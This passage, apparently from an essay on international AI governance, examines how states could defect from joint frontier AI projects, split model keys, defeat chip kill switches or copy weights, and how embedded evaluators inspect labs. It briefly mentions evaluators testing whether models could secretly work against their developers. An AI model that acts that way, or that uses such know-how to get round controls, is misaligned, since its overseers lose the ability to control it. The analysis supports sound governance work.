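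The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but an AI agreement could include them. Shared knowledge, however, would shorten the time inspectors had to find a secret programme. Suppose they have a 30 percent chance of finding one in any year. A state that needs three years to build a frontier model has a 34 percent chance of finishing undetected (0.7 cubed). If training methods from the joint project cut the time to one year, the chance rises to 70 percent. Sharing a model's answers but not its training methods would probably save a cheating state less time.

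A member might also cheat because it suspects that others are cheating. This makes hidden capability dangerous even when nobody has broken the agreement, since a government may start a secret programme as insurance. If inspectors find the programme, the other members can't easily tell whether it was meant as insurance or as an attempt to win.

Seizure by the host is a different kind of defection. The host already has the machines and staff, so it doesn't need to hide anything or catch up. Stafford and Trager (2022) note in *The IAEA Solution* that states such as the United States can nationalise technologies that matter to their security. The other members could make seizure less tempting if they had enough capability to start again elsewhere, but that would also make it easier for them to leave.

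### Breaking a payout agreement

A rival can also cheat on a payout agreement by taking the money and continuing its research in secret. But if it leaves the agreement, it doesn't take the leader's training methods or a copy of the leader's model with it.

The four cases above show how much this difference could matter. Suppose an agreement breaks down and enmity returns to 1. A leader that had promised a payout still has a lead of 0.2, so its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A leader that had shared control has a lead of only 0.1, so its safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

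Control-sharing can make up for this by failing less often. In the two arrangements that give a safety level of 0.5 while they last, a payout with a 40 percent chance of breaking down gives the leader an average safety of 0.38 (60 percent of 0.5 plus 40 percent of 0.2). Control-sharing gives the same average if it has a 30 percent chance of breaking down. In this example, control-sharing is safer if it fails less than three quarters as often as the payout. These numbers are also illustrative, and they leave out the chance that a payout's recipient uses the money to catch up.

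Stafford and Trager, whose paper is also a preliminary draft, give a reason why sharing technology might last longer than paying cash. Cash payments are subject to the commitment problem because a rival paid in advance can keep racing, and a leader that pays in instalments can stop paying once it is far enough ahead.

Instead, the leader could share some of its discoveries in return for the rival giving up a particular line of research. The rival would keep up with the leader well enough to resume racing if the leader stopped sharing. So the rival's ability to defect, which looks like the main danger of sharing control, also gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

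Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even when the two sides can't monitor each other perfectly. But when the rewards for winning are high, the gap between the sides must be neither too large nor too small. A rival too far behind can't threaten the leader with a race, while one very close presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept a deal. Their proposal is therefore more promising for a rival with a serious AI programme than for a country starting from nothing.

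The shared discoveries would also have to be useful enough to keep the rival's threat credible without being the dangerous technology itself, and in AI the two are hard to separate. The proposal therefore reduces the commitment problem partly by accepting some proliferation.

### Joint work that gives less away

Rivals can cooperate on AI safety without building frontier models together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of safety research would be least risky for rivals to do together. It considers whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities generally, help one rival more than the other, reveal secrets or give a partner a chance to cause harm.

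| Joint work | What a rival might gain | How partners could limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for verifying claims about AI | Details of data centres and chips, or a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance | Check only agreed facts, publish the methods and reward people who find flaws |
| Shared safety rules and procedures | Rules that favour its own companies | Write down what both sides already know |
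| Shared software or computing power | Tools and compute for its own models, or hidden access to a partner's systems | Share general software for running tests |
| Joint testing of models | Ways to bring out dangerous abilities, or access to the models | Test for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and shared rules to be the easier areas for cooperation. Writing safety rules doesn't require access to a partner's models. A method for verifying how much computing power a training run used probably wouldn't help anyone train a better model, although inspectors might learn about a data centre's security while using it.

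Joint testing can reveal how to make a model more useful, because testers often look for the best way to get it to do a difficult task. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Sharing a similar discovery about designing pathogens or breaking into networks would be much more dangerous.

Rivals have cooperated in limited ways before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but limited what they could see by requiring approved sensors with a fixed resolution.

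Commercial partnerships have been less contained, and knowledge can spread through them without anyone breaking an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues note that American companies' joint ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The exchange also benefited others, since in 2015 researchers at the laboratory introduced a widely used method for training very deep neural networks.

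Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on their own judgement of the risks rather than a comparison of past projects, and they don't try to estimate how much each kind of cooperation would improve safety. Cooperation that leaks little knowledge may also do little to reduce enmity. For example, a rival that helps to write testing rules learns almost nothing about building a frontier model, but may feel no better about losing the race.

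Safety research can also make a race more dangerous without leaking any capability. In one of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's examples, enmity is 0.3 and both states hold back their most powerful technology if each attempt to use it has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 16 percent, both states use the technology immediately, and the overall risk rises. At higher levels of enmity, states are more likely to be using their riskiest technology already, so the same research is more likely to make them safer.

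## Whether rivals can have a say without the means

Some proposals would let rivals inspect a frontier project, discuss its plans and stop it in an emergency, but not run or copy its model. For example, China might send inspectors to an American data centre, hear about each large training run in advance and have the right to order a halt. It would not gain a hacking tool or hold a copy of the model that could leak.

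Cryptographers and engineers have designed devices that might enforce a halt even if the host state objects, but most of them protect a project better from thieves than from the host state.

### Splitting the key

Forethought proposes encrypting the joint project's weights so that nobody can read them unless six of the nine founding governments agree. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way to do this, threshold secret sharing, in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). His method works because countless straight lines pass through any single point, so it takes a second point to determine which line is meant.

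Suppose three governments want to split the key 5 so that any two of them can recover it. They use arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, and gives each government a different point on the line that starts at 5 and has that slope.

| Government | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 | 0 |
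| C | 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 | 3 |

If A and B pool their shares, they see that the line goes from 8 to 0, which is three steps forward on this clock. Three steps back from 8 gives the key, 5. On its own, A knows only that the line passes through 8. The key would be 8 if the slope were 0, 7 if it were 1, and so on through all eleven numbers. Because the computer chose the slope at random, all eleven are equally likely as far as A can tell.

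To require six shares, the computer uses a curve with five random numbers in its formula instead of one. Six points determine the curve, but five points fit every possible key equally well. Five governments that pooled their shares would therefore learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they had.

A key is easier to split than a model, because each share has to be as large as the secret. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, while the key that encrypts it can be 32 bytes long.

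Splitting the key makes theft from the governments much harder. With nine full copies and a 3 percent yearly risk for each, the chance of at least one theft was 24 percent a year. If each share carries the same independent risk, the chance that thieves get six in one year is about 1 in 18 million. The real risk would be higher, since one software flaw could expose several shares and a patient thief could collect them over many years. The governments can guard against slow theft by regularly drawing a new random curve for the same key, so that old shares don't work with new ones.

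If up to three governments lost their shares, the others could still decrypt the model. But any four could keep it encrypted by withholding their shares.

### The moment of decryption

To run the model, six governments send their shares to a data centre, where a computer rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the chips. From then on, whoever controls the building can try to copy the weights, and could run a successful copy without anyone else's consent. In Forethought's plan, the United States would host half of the computing power. A host could also try to copy the weights earlier, during training, because they are produced on its machines before anyone encrypts them.

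Confidential computing narrows the gap. A chip with this feature encrypts data before sending it outside its protected area, and uses a secret built in by the manufacturer to sign a report on the software it is running. The governments could release their shares only after checking the report, and staff at the data centre would see only encrypted data.

But a host government can open the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips too. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against this kind of physical attack. A state that owned the data centre would have better laboratories than these researchers and as much time as it wanted.

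Computers can also calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, but for a large model this is usually thousands of times slower or worse.

Another option is to place half of a model's layers in one country and half in another, so that neither host holds the whole model. A message takes roughly 70 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back. A model split between the two cities would need one round trip for each piece of text it produced, which would limit a single conversation to about 14 pieces a second, a tolerable speed for a chatbot. Training across the Atlantic would be much harder, and a host with half the layers might be able to train a substitute for the rest for less money than it would take to build a new model.

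### Kill switches

If the shared kill switches in Forethought's plan work by sending an order to stop, the host can defeat them by cutting the cable. Bostrom's remote off switch avoids this because the machines stop when they no longer receive a signal from abroad.

Such a system could give every chip a permit that expires after a day. The chip would check the signatures on each new permit and shut down if no new permit arrived. The host couldn't forge the signatures, though it might be able to alter the chip that checks them.

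A permit lasting a day would give the host time to steal a model, since two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to copy over a connection carrying ten gigabits a second. The project's chips would stop when the permit ran out, but the host could then run the copied weights on its other chips, which a switch on the project's data centres wouldn't affect. Permits lasting ten minutes would leave less time for copying, but then a brief communications failure could shut down the whole project.

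Requiring two founders to agree before the project stops prevents most honest false alarms, as the earlier calculations showed, and also helps against coercion. Suppose an attacker has a 3 percent chance each year of taking over any one founder's switch, by threatening an official or breaking into a computer. The attacker's yearly chance of being able to stop the project is 24 percent if one switch is enough and about 3 percent if it takes two.

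Designs that treat silence as an order to stop also let an attacker force a stop without stealing any keys, by blocking enough governments' messages. It might do so at the start of a cyberattack, when the project's models are helping to defend hospitals or power grids. Officials could also have a duress code, which looks valid to the person threatening them but warns the other governments.

A switch should pause the machines instead of erasing their keys, so the founders can undo a mistaken or coerced stop. Even so, a host that feared losing its data centres in a crisis would have a reason to keep spare chips outside the system.

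### Controls built into chips

Manufacturers could make the rule even harder for the host to tamper with by building it into the chip itself. Some of the necessary features exist, since advanced chips can already refuse unapproved software, prove their identity and encrypt data. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Rubin system would extend confidential computing across a full rack of 72 AI processors.

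A chip that enforced an international agreement would also have to track training spread over thousands of other chips, check permits from several governments and withstand attacks by the state that owned it. No commercial AI chip is publicly known to do all this.

Even a much simpler control, verifying where chips are, has caused disputes. In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. In August it published a statement opposing kill switches in chips, because hackers could exploit them. By December, according to Reuters, it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. An operator that wanted to hide its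 chips could therefore leave the software off.

China's suspicion would apply to any shared switch, because a device that lets one government stop another's dangerous training run could also let it sabotage hospitals or weapons systems that use the same chips. Each side would want to inspect the design and watch the manufacturing, and might still prefer domestic chips.

Chips already in use would lack the controls. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and all new chips had the controls, the old chips would provide one eighth of total compute after three years. But nearly all of them would remain, enough to run large numbers of stolen models.

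### What NATO shared

NATO faced a similar choice in the 1960s. West Germany and other allies depended on American nuclear weapons but had little say over their use, and American officials worried that the Germans might eventually want their own. Under the proposed Multilateral Force, the allies would have shared 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several countries on each ship. They would have paid for the ships and owned them jointly, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing.

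West Germany was the fleet's strongest European supporter. Britain was reluctant, and the Soviet Union objected that the fleet would bring West Germany closer to nuclear weapons, which complicated talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet in December 1964.

Two years later NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discuss nuclear strategy and the conditions for using the weapons. The United States told its allies more about its forces and plans, and in 1969 they agreed on guidelines for the first use of short-range nuclear weapons. The final decision stayed with the American president, or with the British prime minister for British weapons. In 1962 the allies had agreed to consult before any nuclear use, but only if time and circumstances allowed.

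The new group satisfied West Germany enough that it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, though some West German leaders bitterly resented the treaty. The West German government also gained some influence. In 1977 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned that an American-Soviet agreement limited to long-range weapons would leave Western Europe exposed, and two years later NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe and offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons.

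France wanted more than consultation. It had tested its own bomb in 1960, and President de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its cities to defend European ones. He rejected the Multilateral Force in 1963 and took France out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966, before the Nuclear Planning Group existed. France rejoined the command in 2009 but has never joined the group.

Coded locks allowed allies to host nuclear weapons without being able to fire them alone. In late 1960, members of the US Congress visited bases in Europe and found German aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American soldier. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The ally provided the aircraft and pilot, while American officers kept the code and could release it only on the president's orders. Either government could therefore prevent an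 attack, because the Americans could withhold the code and the ally could refuse to fly.

An AI project would reverse these positions. The United States locked its own bombs against weaker allies, and its soldiers guarded them. In Forethought's plan, weaker allies would lock a model in American data centres, where they couldn't send soldiers to guard it. A lock on a bomb also has to hold only until the owner recovers the weapon, whereas a copied model can't be recovered.

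The countries that settled for consultation were all allies under American protection. China has its own frontier developers and doesn't rely on the United States for its defence, so its position looks more like that of France, which tested its own nuclear bomb in 1960, than that of West Germany.

### The call of September 2026

Many governments are asking for an arrangement closer to the Nuclear Planning Group than to the Multilateral Force. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 leaders who signed it at launch want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set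 standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The signatories of the call for global oversight of frontier AI don't ask for model weights, votes over training runs or the power to stop them. The call isn't binding and doesn't define its thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign at launch. Of the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan, only Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed then.

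The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that Washington and Beijing instead set up their own dialogue, which does not verify either side's conduct or include other countries. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to a summary of LaForge and Orr's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

On 9 November President Macron brought governments and seven AI companies together for the Paris Call, and the American treasury secretary took part. Participating developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to set up ways of interrupting those systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The developers and governments also agreed to publish test results that aren't sensitive.

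The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The promise about interrupting models also gives foreign governments no means to interrupt them. By the time of a UN summit in Barbados, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. At the summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. He wants it in place next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

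### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI companies have begun to offer inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could question staff and watch a model during training, whereas most outside testers see only a nearly finished model.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators should be able to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, but that no standards exist yet for what they may see or how they report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

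Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the safety evaluation, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine. But Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

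On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators but argues that they give far less access than employees have. METR's first assessment covers only one large training run. Transluce will work for six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. None of the four will focus mainly on whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

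According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI to have substantive conversations with employees who aren't on the approved list, and none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

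OpenAI can request redactions, but Apollo says OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators. States can also reject particular IAEA inspectors, so this alone doesn't make inspection worthless. But states can abuse that right. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and the IAEA said this seriously affected its work.

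Access also doesn't guarantee that evaluators will understand what they see. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered worse than their own. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR that it is very difficult to infer from a test how a model will behave elsewhere (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

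### A say the host can withdraw

Britain's recent experience supports the objection that a say without the means may count for little. Its AI Security Institute tests American models before release, but the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities considered them secure. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which relays a report from October 2026, says the administration later reversed this. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Britain's AI minister, when asked whether the new arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

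A rival in Britain's position would need something to withhold in return. LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits, and Macron wants a similar condition based on the Paris Call. This could influence a company that needs foreign customers, but it would do less to restrain a government that expected AI to give it a decisive military advantage.

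Inspection can be useful even if the host can ignore the inspectors, because it warns the rival of a breach. Suppose a host that breaks the agreement needs twelve months to gain a decisive lead, and its rival needs nine months to rebuild its own programme. If inspectors expose the breach after one month, the rival can rebuild with two months to spare, but if they expose it after six, the rival will finish three months too late. Inspection protects only a rival that has kept enough chips and skilled people to restart.

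### What inspectors learn

The opposite objection is that inspectors may learn too much. In late 2026 METR used staff interviews and internal data covering about 11 weeks to conclude that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that explaining what drove the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. METR said the removed material included some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

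The redactions kept this information from the public, but METR's researchers had already seen it. If they had worked for the Chinese government, redacting their report would not have kept the information from Beijing. Inspectors can also secretly serve someone other than the body that sent them. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for intercepting Iraqi military communications.

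A rival's inspectors could instead check how a model was trained without seeing the model itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are processing. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer has to match each fingerprint to a record of the training run that produced those weights. A computer that both sides trust then repeats short parts of the run to check the record. The inspectors learn how large the run was and whether it followed agreed rules, but the fingerprints don't reveal the weights.

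Random checks can work even if they cover few chips. If a developer uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for a secret run, inspectors who check 100 chips have a 0.6 percent chance of missing all of them (0.95 to the hundredth power). Inspectors can't catch a run on chips they don't know about, so they would also need reliable records of who owns the world's advanced chips.

These checks could support a right to stop any training run above an agreed size. But a rival can't use them to find out whether a smaller model can design a pathogen or break into a power grid, because that requires testing the model. A neutral organisation could test it at the host's site and tell the rival only whether it had passed. The rival would then have to trust the testers' judgement as well as the host's honesty.
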